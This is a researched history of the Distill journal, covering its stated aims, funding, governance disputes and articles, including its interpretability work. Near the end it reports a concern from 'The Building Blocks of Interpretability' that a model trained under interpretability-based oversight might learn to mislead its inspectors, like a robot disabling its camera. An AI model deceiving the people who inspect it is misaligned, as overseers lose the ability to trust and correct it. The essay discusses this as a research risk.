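Some version of the About page existed at the launch. Carter and Olah's Google post directed readers to an "overview page", and Frank Xu, a master's student in Shanghai, linked to the About page when he told his laboratory's mailing list about the new journal. Xu (2017) wrote *Google Research released Distill, a new open science journal* at 4:20 a.m. on 21 March, when it was still the afternoon of 20 March in California. He repeated Google's phrase about human understanding and did not quote the About page.

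The passage itself reads as if it was written at the launch. It uses the future tense for what Distill "will provide", while an editor adding a new reason in 2019 would more naturally have described what the journal was already providing. The page's three interactive illustrations, of the Neural Turing Machine, t-SNE and handwriting, all come from articles that were online when the journal launched. Nielsen listed the same three subjects in his post, under the headings of attention, visualising data and generating handwriting. In March 2018 Distill published *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which is entirely about interfaces for explaining what networks do and had better illustrations for a passage about transparency. Someone writing the passage after that would have had little reason to choose the handwriting network. The page's mention of research debt doesn't suggest a later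 date either, because Olah introduced the term to his readers on launch day.

These clues are good evidence for the passage as a whole but weaker for its exact words, because an editor could have added "and safely control" to an existing sentence without changing the tense or the pictures.

A record of changes to the About page would settle the matter. Distill kept its articles in public repositories on GitHub, which stores a dated history of every edit. A copy of Distill's list of public repositories from 2024 or later has 55 entries. The 30 most recently changed, which go back to May 2021, contain articles, templates and a site for drafts, but not the About page. The note about the hiatus is later than May 2021, so if the page had its own public repository, it should be among those 30, unless the note was added after the list was copied. Most likely the page's history is private.

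Contemporary quotations don't settle it either. In May 2017 the data engineer Xavier Bruhiere described the journal in *Google Distill* (2017), a post on the blog of the technical publisher Packt. He quoted the site footer's statement that Distill is dedicated to clear explanations of machine learning. The same words are still at the bottom of the About page, so at least some of the site's wording has survived since its first months. Bruhiere also hoped that Distill would give researchers more confidence in their work and let them push "faster and safer". He may have been echoing the transparency passage, but he didn't quote it or explain what he meant by "safer".

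The passage probably dates from March 2017, then, and the evidence for this is the tense and the pictures rather than a dated copy.

### What "safely control" could mean

In early 2017, writers on transparent machine learning often had ordinary products in mind. A month before the launch, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) held a session on the subject at its annual meeting. *Beyond the Black Box* (2017), the AAAS summary of the session, lists medicine, public services, finance and personal assistants as areas where machine learning was coming into use. It warns that algorithms could not explain their results to the scientists who created them or the people who used them, and that this might delay their adoption if the public would accept only technology it understood. The summary treats transparency as a way to earn trust in systems that already exist.

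"Control" also had an everyday meaning. Maya Gupta, who ran a Google group that worked on black-box problems, gave a talk about how people can get machine learning to do what they want, according to the live notes in Joho the Blog's *[liveblog][PAIR] Maya Gupta on controlling machine learning*. An engineer who wants a model to behave predictably needs this kind of control even if she never thinks about machines more capable than people.

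The rest of the passage fits this meaning. Its opening prediction is about how humans and computers interact, a natural concern for Carter, a designer of interactive graphics. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which Distill's editors wrote with others a year later, lists confidence in how networks would behave in the real world, the detection of bias, and scientific curiosity as reasons for explaining them. The first two are about reliability and fairness, which an engineer could want in a photograph classifier.

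The link between intelligible programs and human control of AI is also older than Distill. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of AI that is smarter than people, quotes Margaret Boden. In 1977 she compared AI researchers to the sorcerer's apprentice, who knew enough magic to make the brooms and buckets do his work, but not enough to stop them flooding the castle. Boden asked how programs could be written so as to "keep control in human hands", and part of her answer was that they should be intelligible, with nothing important hidden in the code. Distill's sentence rests on the same idea, that people must understand a system to control it. Programmers could follow Boden's advice by writing clearer code, but that would not make the weights of a trained network intelligible, because nobody writes them.

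Olah's work on the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" adds some support for this meaning. If he wrote or approved the sentence, he may well have had future systems in mind. But the page is in Distill's name and does not identify who wrote which part. The sentence also does not simply repeat the argument of the paper, which gave transparency a minor role.

The two meanings were less separate than later debates might suggest. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with extreme risks, published *Deep Safety* (2017), a report on that December's NeurIPS conference. The report distinguishes near-term safety, which it calls mainstream, from long-term safety, which was only slowly becoming so. It counts a debate over whether anyone needs interpretability as near-term. This suggests that a machine learning researcher reading Distill's sentence in 2017 would have thought first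 of present-day systems, although one report on one conference can't establish how everyone used the words.

Some people also worked on both sides of the division. The conference lists Dario Amodei, Olah's co-author, as an invited speaker that year at a workshop on transparent and interpretable machine learning in safety-critical environments (Amodei, 2017, *Invited talk 6*). Engineers usually call a system safety-critical if its failure could injure or kill people, as with a medical device. The definition of an accident that Amodei and Olah had published in 2016 covers failures of both present and future systems. People who held that view could write "safely control" without choosing between the two. If Olah helped write the phrase, this is the most natural way to read it, but the sentence doesn't show how much weight he put on either kind of system.

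### A founding reason or a single line

The case for counting safety among Distill's founding reasons rests on the sentence's place on the About page, which was the journal's standing explanation of itself rather than a news item like the announcements. Transparency has its own heading there, at the same level as clear writing and academic credit. It is also the only one of the five reasons that concerns possible effects on people outside research, and the other four would apply almost unchanged to a chemistry journal.

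On the other hand, safety gets one adverb in a page that is otherwise about communication, and five other texts from the same day don't mention it. Neither does "Research Debt", the journal's longest statement of its purpose, which followed two days later. Each omission is weak evidence alone, since a short post must leave out a great deal and Nielsen openly left out the ideas he liked best. But all six texts make some version of the argument about communication, which suggests that this was the reason they were most meant to give the public. Safety was also not left out because it was too contentious for a company blog, at least in Google's case, since Olah had already written about it there.

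The journal's instructions to authors also emphasized communication. In June 2018, Kent Anderson's article on Distill in The Scholarly Kitchen quoted its description of a typical article, whose distinguishing trait was "outstanding communication and a dedication to human understanding". Authors were to judge an article's suitability by asking themselves whether they would put in the time, often more than 100 hours, to write and illustrate it superbly. Distill was open to any machine learning topic that someone was willing to explain very well, whereas a journal with safety as a main purpose might have asked for work on understanding or controlling trained systems. Distill's editors may still have thought that good explanations would make AI safer in the long run, but safety wasn't among their stated criteria.

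Early readers do not seem to have seen Distill as a safety project. Two days after the launch, James Mullenbach, a self-described newcomer to the field, welcomed its emphasis on clear explanation. His ethical worry, in *Distill and 'fairness' in AI research* (Mullenbach, 2017), was that companies could afford more computing power than universities and were more likely to hire people just to explain and visualise research. He also mentioned the concern that someone who published a better explanation than the original paper might "steal" its citations. Together, these points suggest that reducing research debt could have the side effect of letting well-funded laboratories collect credit for ideas that poorer ones had first.

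Anderson suspected that Distill was really Google's house journal, so he had more reason than most to look for a hidden purpose. He concluded that the exact motivation for creating it "remains unclear", and the editors and adviser he emailed did not reply. He considered corporate vanity, and thought Google might be keeping its distance to avoid a publisher's legal liabilities. His guesses did not include AI safety. He may have overlooked the About page's third reason, or have read "safely control" as standard technology-company language.

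## Who paid for Distill and who controlled it

Anderson had some grounds for suspecting that Distill was Google's house journal. Two Google employees edited it, and in its launch post, Carter and Olah described a collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind, YC Research (Y Combinator's research arm) "and others". They also called Distill an independent organisation. Both descriptions can be true because the backers contributed different things, and most of their contributions gave them no say in what the journal published.

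| Kind of backing | Who gave it | What it could influence |
|---|---|---|
| Editors' working time | Olah and Carter of Google Brain, later joined by other volunteers | Which articles appeared, and in what form |
| Steering committee seats | People from OpenAI, DeepMind, YC Research and data visualisation | Advice, and help with conflicts of interest |
| Prize money | Olah, Greg Brockman, Jeff Dean, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy | Awards for explanations published anywhere |
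| Public endorsement | Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Y Combinator | The journal's reputation |

### The editors' working time

Most researchers did not have the design skills to write the kind of article Distill wanted, so the editors helped them. Distill (2018), an update that the editors published that August, estimated that this mentoring could take 20 to 80 hours per article. The journal had published 12 papers by then. If every one had needed this much help, the editors would have spent 240 to 960 hours on them, or up to about half a working year.

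Distill's editors were not paid for their work on the journal, and described themselves as volunteers who did it on top of their normal jobs as researchers. But Google paid Olah and Carter's salaries, and it's hard to say how much of their work on Distill they did on Google's time, especially for the articles they wrote, since publishing is normally part of a research scientist's job. Anderson also reported in The Scholarly Kitchen that Google owned the journal's domain name. Google may therefore have contributed a good deal to Distill even if it never gave the journal any money.

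The editors, who gave their time, also had the most control. According to Distill's submission guidelines, an editor decided whether a submission looked like a fit and chose outside reviewers at their discretion. Reviewers considered whether the article advanced the research community's dialogue, communicated outstandingly well, and was honest about its results and weaknesses. Anyone planning to submit a commentary, dataset or tool had to discuss it with the editors first. Distill could also publish editorials and invited pieces without peer review if it marked them clearly. The guidelines' example of a commentary is "Research Debt", which the two founding editors wrote.

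### The steering committee

Carter and Olah wrote that a steering committee led Distill. On the same day Nielsen, a committee member, wrote that the committee supported the two editors, and that the editors were the key people behind the journal's vision and execution. The known facts about the committee's work fit Nielsen's description better.

At least six people served on the committee. Nielsen was a research fellow at YC Research. Brockman and Karpathy announced that Karpathy, of OpenAI, would serve, and Mohamed and King announced that Mohamed, of DeepMind, would too. In his article for Packt, Xavier Bruhiere named two members from data visualisation, Mike Bostock, creator of the graphics library D3.js, and Amanda Cox, a data journalist at the *New York Times*. The sixth was apparently the machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow. In 2018 the editors said that when they had a conflict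 of interest over an article, they had been finding an independent editor through committee members, and they thanked Goodfellow for his help.

The committee's only other task under the guidelines was to hear concerns about plagiarism or misconduct, which anyone could bring to individual members instead of the editors. Members had no formal part in accepting or rejecting articles, but they could have influenced the editors informally, and both OpenAI and DeepMind had someone in a position to do so.

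### The Distill Prize

The donors gave their money to a prize, not to the journal. The prize began with a $125,000 endowment from Olah, Brockman, Dean, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, according to Distill's page on it. DeepMind was the only laboratory among them. Brockman worked at OpenAI and Dean at Google, but the page lists both as individuals, and OpenAI's announcement also names "Greg", rather than OpenAI, as a funder.

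The prize was for the kind of work that Olah feared did not count as research. He wrote on his blog, colah, that he was contributing $25,000, which was a fifth of the total. Open Philanthropy gave the same amount. Brockman, Dean and DeepMind must have supplied the other $75,000 between them, but they did not announce their individual shares.

Each award was to be $10,000, so the endowment could pay for twelve. Starting in 2018, the prize committee would choose winners every year from work done before 1 January, with the number of awards depending on the amount of outstanding work. People could nominate others but not themselves. Work from any venue was eligible, and Distill articles had no advantage.

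The prize was legally separate from the journal, which neither funded nor awarded it, and Open Philanthropy handled the logistics. Donating to the prize therefore gave a donor no formal control over the journal, though the two were closely connected in practice. When the prize ran late, the journal's editors explained why in the journal, using "we" throughout, and blamed the delay on how they had judged the entries.

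### Why Open Philanthropy contributed

The most direct link in 2017 between Distill's backers and AI safety is a grant that Open Philanthropy recommended that March. Open Philanthropy's record of the grant, *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, lists it under potential risks from advanced AI and names Daniel Dewey as the investigator. Good Ventures, a foundation that worked closely with Open Philanthropy, has a shorter record with the same title, which also places the grant within the work on those risks.

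Dewey reviewed the longer record but did not write it, and Distill staff reviewed it before publication. It gives the award date but not when it was written. It describes the prizes and the effects of the grant as still to come, so its author probably wrote it before the first awards were due in early 2018. That makes it better evidence of the funder's thinking at the time than a recollection from years later would be.

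Open Philanthropy saw the grant as a way to get more work done on a problem it considered important, when institutions often did not support such work. This reasoning is essentially the research debt argument. Open Philanthropy then listed three possible benefits.

One was cultural. The prize could encourage researchers to understand deeply and fully how machine learning systems work, and Open Philanthropy expected this could make undesirable side effects less likely. A researcher with this habit might notice a flaw like the barbell network's reliance on arms before anyone used the system. Open Philanthropy's wording about side effects is close to the "negative side effects" of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but it didn't define the phrase, which could refer to any unwanted behaviour.

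Another benefit was that Open Philanthropy could find and get to know researchers who thought and wrote clearly about how machine learning systems work. It expected that they might also be more open to thinking and writing clearly about the risks of advanced AI. Meeting these researchers could have helped even if no explanation ever made a network safer. This assumes that researchers who explain algorithms clearly are more likely than others to take an unfashionable risk seriously, and Open Philanthropy offered no evidence for that.

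The last benefit, which Distill's About page also suggests, was that clear explanations could over time make machine learning more interpretable and transparent. This could help reduce the risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy said it believed this, but that this benefit "was not a major consideration" in the decision.

It did not say why. One plausible reason is that the prize would mostly have gone to explanations of known techniques. A new interpretability method could have won if its inventor explained it well, but the rules did not favour such work.

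In 2017 the funder agreed that better explanations could lead to interpretable systems but gave the idea little weight, so this wasn't its main reason for paying for Distill's prize. That qualification applies only to interpretability and doesn't show that safety was an afterthought in the grant as a whole. The programme that made the grant existed to reduce risks from AI, and it hoped to meet researchers who might take those risks seriously, which has little to do with clear writing for its own sake.

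Open Philanthropy also estimated that, without its money, there was a 60% chance that someone would have run the prize equally well, a 30% chance that someone would have run it less well, and a 10% chance that it would not have gone ahead. It expected its help with the administration to be significantly useful too.

These percentages don't include the benefit of meeting researchers. In the 60% case, the prize would have gone just as well under another administrator, but that administrator would have dealt with the nominees instead. For a funder that wanted to meet people who explained machine learning well, this contact may have been worth $25,000 and some office work, whatever happened to the prize.

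### What became of the prize

The prize committee aimed to choose the first winners by the end of February 2018. In June, Anderson noted that nobody had announced any. In their August update, the editors wrote that they had received 59 submissions and had not yet made an award. Several were lecture series with many hours of material, which the editors had not expected and had no good way to evaluate. They also admitted that they had been perfectionists. Their new target was Thanksgiving, in late November.

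There is no sign that they met it. The prize page names no winners. The editors' closing essay of July 2021 reports no award, and Distill's About page still advertises "$10,000 Prizes" beside the notice that the journal is on hiatus. A 2025 copy of Open Philanthropy's record still says that the prize "will be awarded". It is unclear what happened to the $125,000.

The editors had run into a version of the problem the prize was meant to address, because judging an explanation properly requires working through it. A lecture series that saves its students weeks of effort still takes a judge many hours. The prize paid the explainers but, as far as its rules show, set aside no money for the judges. Even if the committee had spent the entire endowment on these 59 submissions, only about one in five could have won.

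Open Philanthropy had forecast a 30% chance that the prize would be run worse without its help. Even with its help, the prize was more than five months late by August. But the editors blamed their evaluation of the entries rather than the logistics, so the delay does not show that Open Philanthropy did its part badly. A prize without winners could do little to change the culture of machine learning. The submissions could have given Open Philanthropy the names of researchers to approach, but there is no evidence on whether it used them for this.

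### Anderson's case against Distill

Anderson based his charge that Distill was a Google house journal mainly on a count of its authors. By June 2018 Distill had published ten pieces, which he sorted into seven papers, two commentaries and one visualisation. He counted 26 authors, 21 of them Google employees: 16 at Google Brain, three at Google Cloud and two elsewhere in the company. One of the other five was Nielsen, who sat on the steering committee.

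He also wrote that 12 of the 26 authors had been editors of the journal, but only three people had been both. Olah had co-written six articles, Carter five and Arvind Satyanarayan one, and Anderson added these numbers together, so he counted Olah six times. Editors made up 46% of authorships if the 26 was counted the same way, but only 12% of authors if it is a count of people.

The same uncertainty affects the figure for Google. Anderson said that all three editors worked at Google Brain. If he was counting authorships, removing the editors' 12 leaves 14, nine of them by Google employees. If he was counting people, removing the three editors leaves 23 authors, 18 of them Google employees. Either way, Google employees accounted for most of the rest, so the error doesn't undermine this part of his case.

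Satyanarayan is a weak example of an editor publishing his own work, since he became an editor two months after his article appeared. Even without him, at least seven of the first ten pieces had a founding editor as an author, which is a simpler measure than Anderson's and looks worse for the journal. Olah co-wrote six, and the list of articles on Distill's site shows that Carter wrote another with Nielsen, on intelligence augmentation.

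The prize was open to work published anywhere. Anderson mistakenly thought it was for the best papers in Distill, and asked how the advisory board could judge them fairly when nearly half the authors were editors. It would still have been fair to ask how the editors would treat an entry from their own journal.

He also challenged the claim that Distill was independent. The journal named its publisher as the Distill Working Group, and he found no record, such as a taxpayer number, that either was a legal entity. This is a reasonable objection to the word "organization", but weaker evidence that Google controlled the journal, because a few volunteers can run a journal without registering a company.

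When a commenter pointed out that IBM and Bell Labs had published their own journals, Anderson agreed and said that those companies had put their names on them. He objected that Google did not. He advised the editors to separate Distill from their employer and add an editorial board and a layer of management.

Anderson's figures are consistent with both corporate control and a more innocent explanation. Olah and Carter were starting a journal that required both research and interactive design, few people could do both, and the ones they knew best were their colleagues. The journal would probably have had many Google authors even if Google had taken no interest in it.

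### The editors' replies

The August 2018 update came out two months after Anderson's article and covers much of the same ground, but it doesn't mention him, so it may not have been a direct reply. The editors wrote that Distill had a small pool of possible authors and editors, many of whom knew each other, which created many potential conflicts of interest. They considered this typical of a young field and expected it to improve as the team grew. As a first step, they invited Satyanarayan, who came from data visualisation and human-computer interaction, to join.

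They also introduced a procedure for conflicts of interest that did not depend on the steering committee. Under the guidelines, editors may not help review a paper they wrote or cannot judge objectively. They must appoint an "acting editor" from the relevant research community who is at arm's length from the authors. Distill names the acting editor if it publishes the article. Editors must also disclose any earlier relationship with an author.

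This was a real safeguard, but the editors still chose who would judge their colleague's work. It also came after Distill had reviewed its first articles informally, with no official policy. Readers could check much of the process because Distill made the reviews public when it published an article. Few journals do this, and a company that wanted to hide its influence over a journal would have had little reason to allow it.

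The update also includes figures relevant to Anderson's suggestion that Distill might be a corporate vanity journal. Over a million people had visited it, and other researchers had cited its papers 23 times on average. The editors calculated that this average would put Distill in the top 2% of indexed journals, but called the comparison somewhat unfair because it is easier to publish mostly influential papers when you publish very few. The citations suggest that researchers outside the journal found the articles useful, but they don't show that the review was independent.

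Distill (2021), the essay in which the editors closed the journal to new submissions, addresses the criticism more openly, again without naming Anderson. The editors knew some people saw editors' articles in the journal as a sign of corruption and the journal as a vehicle for promoting its editors. They could understand why publishing these articles looked dubious, even when someone at arm's length had made the decision. To avoid that impression, they had held back several of their own articles that they thought would have been valuable to readers.

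They still thought their articles were a good thing about Distill. Each had taken an immense amount of work, and they suspected that for every critic there were many happy readers who said nothing. They also described another way editors could end up as authors. Some editors had helped so much with an article, for more than 50 hours in some early cases, that its authors offered to add their names. An editor who accepted got fair credit for the work but could no longer judge the article independently. Even if a different editor handled it, the article added to the number of articles by editors, which critics complained about.

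This defends the articles well but the journal only partly. Anyone can put a good article on a website, but Distill's founders wanted a journal for the academic credit it could give, and that credit is worth less if the author helps run the journal. The editors came close to saying so when they wrote that a structure which makes a public good look corrupt might not be a good one.

The balance changed over time. ML Anthology's *Distill 2019* lists eight papers for that year, and Olah or Carter co-wrote only two of them, compared with at least seven of Distill's first ten. Some of the fall may reflect the editors' decision to hold back their own work. The editors also no longer all worked at one company after Olah moved to OpenAI and Satyanarayan to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Anderson's description of a journal written and edited mainly inside Google fits Distill's first two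 years much better than the later ones.

### Whether a backer steered Distill on safety

The launch announcements, the grant record and the editors' two accounts of the journal's problems contain no mention of a backer asking for an article on AI safety or trying to stop one. The editors' accounts are the most informative, because the editors wrote frankly about delays, exhaustion and accusations of corruption, and pressure from a funder would have belonged among those problems. But some of the editors worked for the organisations that might have applied such pressure, and they could have been reluctant to report it.

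Open Philanthropy had the clearest interest in safety but was poorly placed to pursue it. It funded the prize rather than the journal, and the prize's stated aim did not mention safety. It hoped to interest researchers in the risks of advanced AI, which was a way to influence people rather than what a journal published.

Google was in a stronger position to influence Distill because it employed the founding editors and could have told them to avoid a contentious subject. But Distill published "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists", by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, in 2019, so AI safety was not off limits by then. That one article doesn't show that a backer wanted more like it.

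If someone steered authors towards or away from safety, outsiders might not be able to tell. Distill published the reviews of articles it accepted, but the reviews of rejected articles became public only if their authors released them. An editor could also have discouraged a proposal in conversation before anyone submitted it.

Olah was better placed than any outside backer to bring safety into the journal. He helped decide what it published, co-wrote most of its early articles, and had helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" before the journal launched. He gave as much to the prize as Open Philanthropy did, but he could influence Distill without attaching conditions to a donation. If concern about future AI systems affected the journal's contents, it most likely did so through the articles he chose to write and edit.

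## What Distill published and the reasons its articles gave

ML Anthology, an online index of machine learning papers, lists 43 titles in its yearly pages from *Distill 2016* to *Distill 2021*. Only one is about AI safety. Nearly half are about interpretability, and Olah co-wrote most of those. If safety shaped what Distill published, it probably did so through the interpretability articles, so the reasons their authors gave for the work matter more than the titles.

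### Sorting the papers

Distill's front page has 32 entries. Two are editorials, and two are "threads", which collect short articles on one narrow topic. ML Anthology leaves out the editorials and lists the 13 articles inside the threads separately, for a total of 43. Distill's issues run from September 2016 to September 2021, according to its *Information for Archivists & Librarians*, so it was still publishing two months after the editors closed it to new submissions.

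Distill's guidelines for authors divided articles into research, exposition, commentary, and resources such as datasets. These types don't show whether an article related to interpretability or safety, so the table below groups articles by subject instead. An article counts as AI safety if its title or Distill's one-line summary is about getting AI to do what people want. It counts as interpretability if it studies what trained networks have learned or how they compute their outputs, or develops methods for finding out. It counts as exposition if it mainly explains a technique that researchers already used. Everything else is under "other".

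| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 20 |
| Exposition | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| AI safety | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| All papers | 4 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 13 | 10 | 43 |

*Feature-wise transformations* (2018), by Vincent Dumoulin and colleagues, is a typical expository article. It begins with the practical point that many tasks combine several sources of information, such as a picture and a question about it, and then explains a family of techniques for combining them. Other expository articles cover attention, Gaussian processes and graph neural networks. The interpretability papers range from general methods for visualising networks to a study of curve-detecting neurons in one network. "Research Debt" is listed under "other", along with a list of open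 questions about image-generating networks and five papers on self-organising systems.

Some papers could fit in other categories. "Differentiable Image Parameterizations" is about a tool for both studying networks and making art, and counts here as interpretability. "Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts" counts as exposition, although it also reports a new finding. A discussion of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, is under "other", but some researchers would consider adversarial examples a safety topic. Moving these papers would change the totals only slightly.

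Counting each thread as one work makes a bigger difference, because nine of the interpretability papers are short articles in a single thread, most of them about one network. Counted this way, Distill published 30 works: 12 of exposition, 11 on interpretability, one on safety and six others. Distill therefore published more papers on interpretability than on anything else, but interpretability was not the subject of most of its separate projects.

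Distill shifted from exposition toward interpretability. Of its 12 papers from 2016 to 2018, six are exposition and four are about interpretability. Of the 23 from 2020 and 2021, three are exposition and 14 are about interpretability. The shift also holds if each thread counts as one paper, since three of the ten papers from those two years are then exposition and five are about interpretability.

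Much of this shift reflects one group's research. Olah co-wrote 17 of the 20 interpretability papers but four of the other 23. Of the 22 papers he did not co-write, nine are exposition and three are about interpretability. Other authors mostly used the journal for the purpose its founders announced in 2017, while Olah and his collaborators increasingly used it to publish discoveries about the insides of networks. The lists don't show whether the editors encouraged this or received few interpretability papers from anyone else.

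In their August 2018 update, Distill's editors reported over a million readers, 2.9 million views and an average of 23 citations for the 12 papers published by then. They acknowledged that the small number of papers made the comparison with other journals somewhat unfair. Their use of Google Scholar, which usually finds more citations than other indexes, may also have raised the average.

The update also says that some recent articles came with notebooks, pages of working code that readers could run and change in a browser. The editors hoped these would make the large jump from reading a paper to building on it more gradual. Over 6,000 readers had opened a notebook, about 3% of those who had viewed those articles. This suggests that most people came to read, although several thousand readers trying out the code is a lot for an academic article.

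### A fault in a standard operation

Olah and Carter argued in "Research Debt" that explaining an idea and improving it largely go together. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (2016), published the autumn before, is a good example. Many image-generating networks left a faint checkerboard pattern in their images, especially where the colours were strong. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah traced the pattern to a standard operation and showed how to remove it.

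An image-generating network usually starts with a small, rough image and enlarges it in several steps, adding detail at each one. The usual way to enlarge it was deconvolution, in which each point in the small image produces a patch of the larger one using a filter, a short list of weights that the network learns. Where patches overlap, their values add up. The result depends on the width of the filter and on the stride, the distance from the start of one patch to the start of the next.

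For a single row of pixels, with a filter of width 3 and a stride of 2, the first input point contributes to outputs 1 to 3, the second to outputs 3 to 5, and the third to outputs 5 to 7. Outputs 3 and 5 get two contributions each, but output 4 gets one, and this alternation continues along the row. If every input and every weight equals 1, the flat input row turns into stripes of alternating 2s and 1s. With a filter of width 4, the points contribute to outputs 1 to 4, 3 to 6, 5 to 8 and so on, so every output away from the edges gets two contributions. In general, the overlap is even only if the stride divides the width of the filter.

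In a two-dimensional image, the same thing happens across the rows and down the columns, and the two counts multiply. A pixel can receive 1 × 1, 1 × 2 or 2 × 2 contributions, so some pixels get four times as many as others, compared with twice as many in a single row. The pixels with the most contributions form a regular grid.

A network could in principle learn weights that cancel the pattern. Call the three weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. When the input is flat, with every value equal to 1, the outputs alternate between w₁ + w₃ and w₂, so they are equal only if

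w₂ = w₁ + w₃.

The network would have to keep a balance like this while also learning to draw images. Odena and colleagues found that networks struggle to do so, and that the restriction uses up some of their capacity. A filter of width 4 helps, but its outputs alternate between w₁ + w₃ and w₂ + w₄, and training can easily make these sums unequal too. Odena and colleagues still saw the pattern in networks with even overlap, although it seemed milder.

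Their remedy was to enlarge the image and filter it in separate steps. The network first copies each pixel into a block of identical pixels, then passes an ordinary filter over the result one pixel at a time. Every pixel away from the edges now gets the same number of contributions through the same weights, so a flat area stays flat whatever weights the network learns. They also tried a smoother enlargement that blends neighbouring pixels, but had trouble making it work and were not sure why.

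"Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts" tested its remedy, which replaces deconvolution, on a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images while another tries to tell them from real ones. With deconvolution in the last two layers, the images had patterns at two scales. With deconvolution in only the last layer, the coarser pattern disappeared, and without any deconvolution, both disappeared. The patterns were visible even before training, when the weights were still random, which is strong evidence that deconvolution caused them rather than anything peculiar to adversarial training. The remedy also worked for networks that redraw photographs in the style of a painting.

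The explanation also accounts for the link with strong colours. A network can produce an average colour using only the constant that each layer adds to its output. The further a colour is from the average, the more the deconvolution must contribute, and the more visible its unevenness becomes.

Odena and colleagues judged the results by eye and left more thorough experiments to forthcoming papers from Google Brain. Some of their explanation was already known. They cited a 2014 student project on uneven overlap, and noted that researchers had already had success with roughly similar resizing methods when sharpening small images. According to the article's contributions note, Odena and Olah recognised the connection between deconvolution and the artifacts. Their work is close to what "Research Debt" describes as digesting an idea, since useful knowledge was already available but most people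 building these networks weren't using it. But the article doesn't record whether they made the connection while trying to explain deconvolution or wrote the explanation because they had already made it.

The immediate benefit was better-looking images, a gain in capabilities. Odena and colleagues ended by suggesting there was "low-hanging fruit" for anyone who thought carefully about how networks are put together. Olah later used the article as an example in the debate about whether understanding networks speeds up AI progress.

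The finding also helped with interpretability. To train a network, the programmer works backwards from the error to calculate gradients, which give the direction in which to change each weight. In many image networks this backward pass includes deconvolution, so the same checkerboard can appear in the gradients. Researchers who visualise what a neuron responds to also rely on gradients, so the pattern contaminates their pictures. Odena and colleagues showed that DeepDream's images had severe artifacts when the network was always applied at the same position, and fewer when the position changed at each step. They suspected that uneven gradients might also make networks easier to fool, but had not investigated this.

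Later Distill articles built on this part of the work. Olah and his co-authors had to suppress high-frequency noise to get usable pictures of what neurons detect, and in 2018 they had to cancel out checkerboard patterns to show which parts of an image had influenced a network's decision. An article on drawing better pictures thus explained a flaw in the tools researchers used to study networks.

Gabriel Goh's "Why Momentum Really Works" (2017) is a clearer case of an author learning from his own explanation. Momentum is a common addition to training in which each change to the weights carries over part of the previous change, as a ball rolling downhill keeps some of its speed. Specialists analyse it with eigenvalues, numbers that describe how sharply the error curves in different directions and so how easily training makes progress in each. Goh built interactive diagrams that let readers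 explore this analysis. According to the editors' 2018 update, he discovered while building them that his own understanding was incomplete, because momentum flattened the spectrum of eigenvalues in surprising ways.

Here the insight came after the explanation. But this account comes from the editors, who were listing the journal's successes, and they described a gap in one author's thinking rather than a result new to the field. Neither the checkerboard article nor the momentum article was about safety. They support the founders' belief that good explanations improve understanding. Anyone who hoped Distill would make AI safer also had to believe this.

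### From curiosity to oversight

*Feature Visualization*, by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, was the first of Distill's major interpretability articles and came out in November 2017. It opens by noting a "growing sense that neural networks need to be interpretable to humans" and says that the field of interpretability formed in response to these concerns. It does not specify the concerns, which could have been about accidents, discrimination, or not knowing how a useful tool works. Google Research's announcement, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), appealed to curiosity by asking readers whether they had ever wondered what goes on inside neural networks.

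"Feature Visualization," by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, refined the technique behind the DeepDream barbell to show what individual neurons detect. It explains why a researcher would generate an image rather than search photographs for ones that make a neuron fire. Photographs contain things that merely accompany whatever the neuron detects, whereas everything in a generated image is there because it made the neuron fire more. Anyone who wants to predict how a network will behave in unfamiliar conditions needs to separate what a neuron detects from what accompanies it, but the article's opening presents the method as a way to understand networks, not as a safety measure.

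The safety purpose became explicit four months later. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, by Olah, Arvind Satyanarayan, Carter and others, opens by giving confidence, bias and curiosity as general reasons for interpretability. In the last sentence, Olah and his colleagues wrote that if researchers could build powerful and trustworthy interfaces for looking inside networks, interpretability could enable "meaningful human oversight" and help in building "fair, safe, and aligned AI systems". Aligned systems have aims that match what people intend.

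The article also suggests how this might work. Programmers train most models to meet simple objectives, but much of what people want is subtle and hard to express mathematically. One promising approach is to train a model on people's feedback about its behaviour. This can fail when a problem isn't clear from the behaviour people see. A model may discriminate too subtly for anyone to point to it in a single case, or a decision may have harmful consequences that never occur during training. The article proposes that people also judge how the model reached its decision, using interfaces that show its internal workings. Programmers might then be able to train models to make the right decisions for the right reasons.

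This is essentially a proposal for scalable oversight, one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". That 2016 paper did not use transparency to solve any of the five, but two years later Olah and his new co-authors described how transparency could help with this one. They also supplied some of the steps in the argument that were missing from the sentence about safe control on Distill's About page.

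They acknowledged a serious danger in their proposal. A model trained to look good in an interface might learn to mislead the people inspecting it instead of becoming good, much like a cleaning robot that disables its camera to avoid seeing a mess. The interfaces would then have to withstand something like an opponent, which is much harder than helping a curious researcher. They also devoted a section to whether the interfaces could be trusted even without this pressure. Some neurons respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, and recent research suggested that many methods for working out which neurons caused a decision were unreliable. They thought their own use of these methods was more reliable, partly because they mostly looked at relationships between high-level features instead of individual pixels, but they agreed that the interfaces needed improvement.

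The article developed its argument fairly well but did not test it by training a model with feedback on its reasoning. Most of the article is about how to design and combine interfaces. For example, an interface can show readers that a network given an image of a Labrador detects floppy ears, and how much this contributes to its answer. The conclusion mentions both fairness and safety and gives neither priority.

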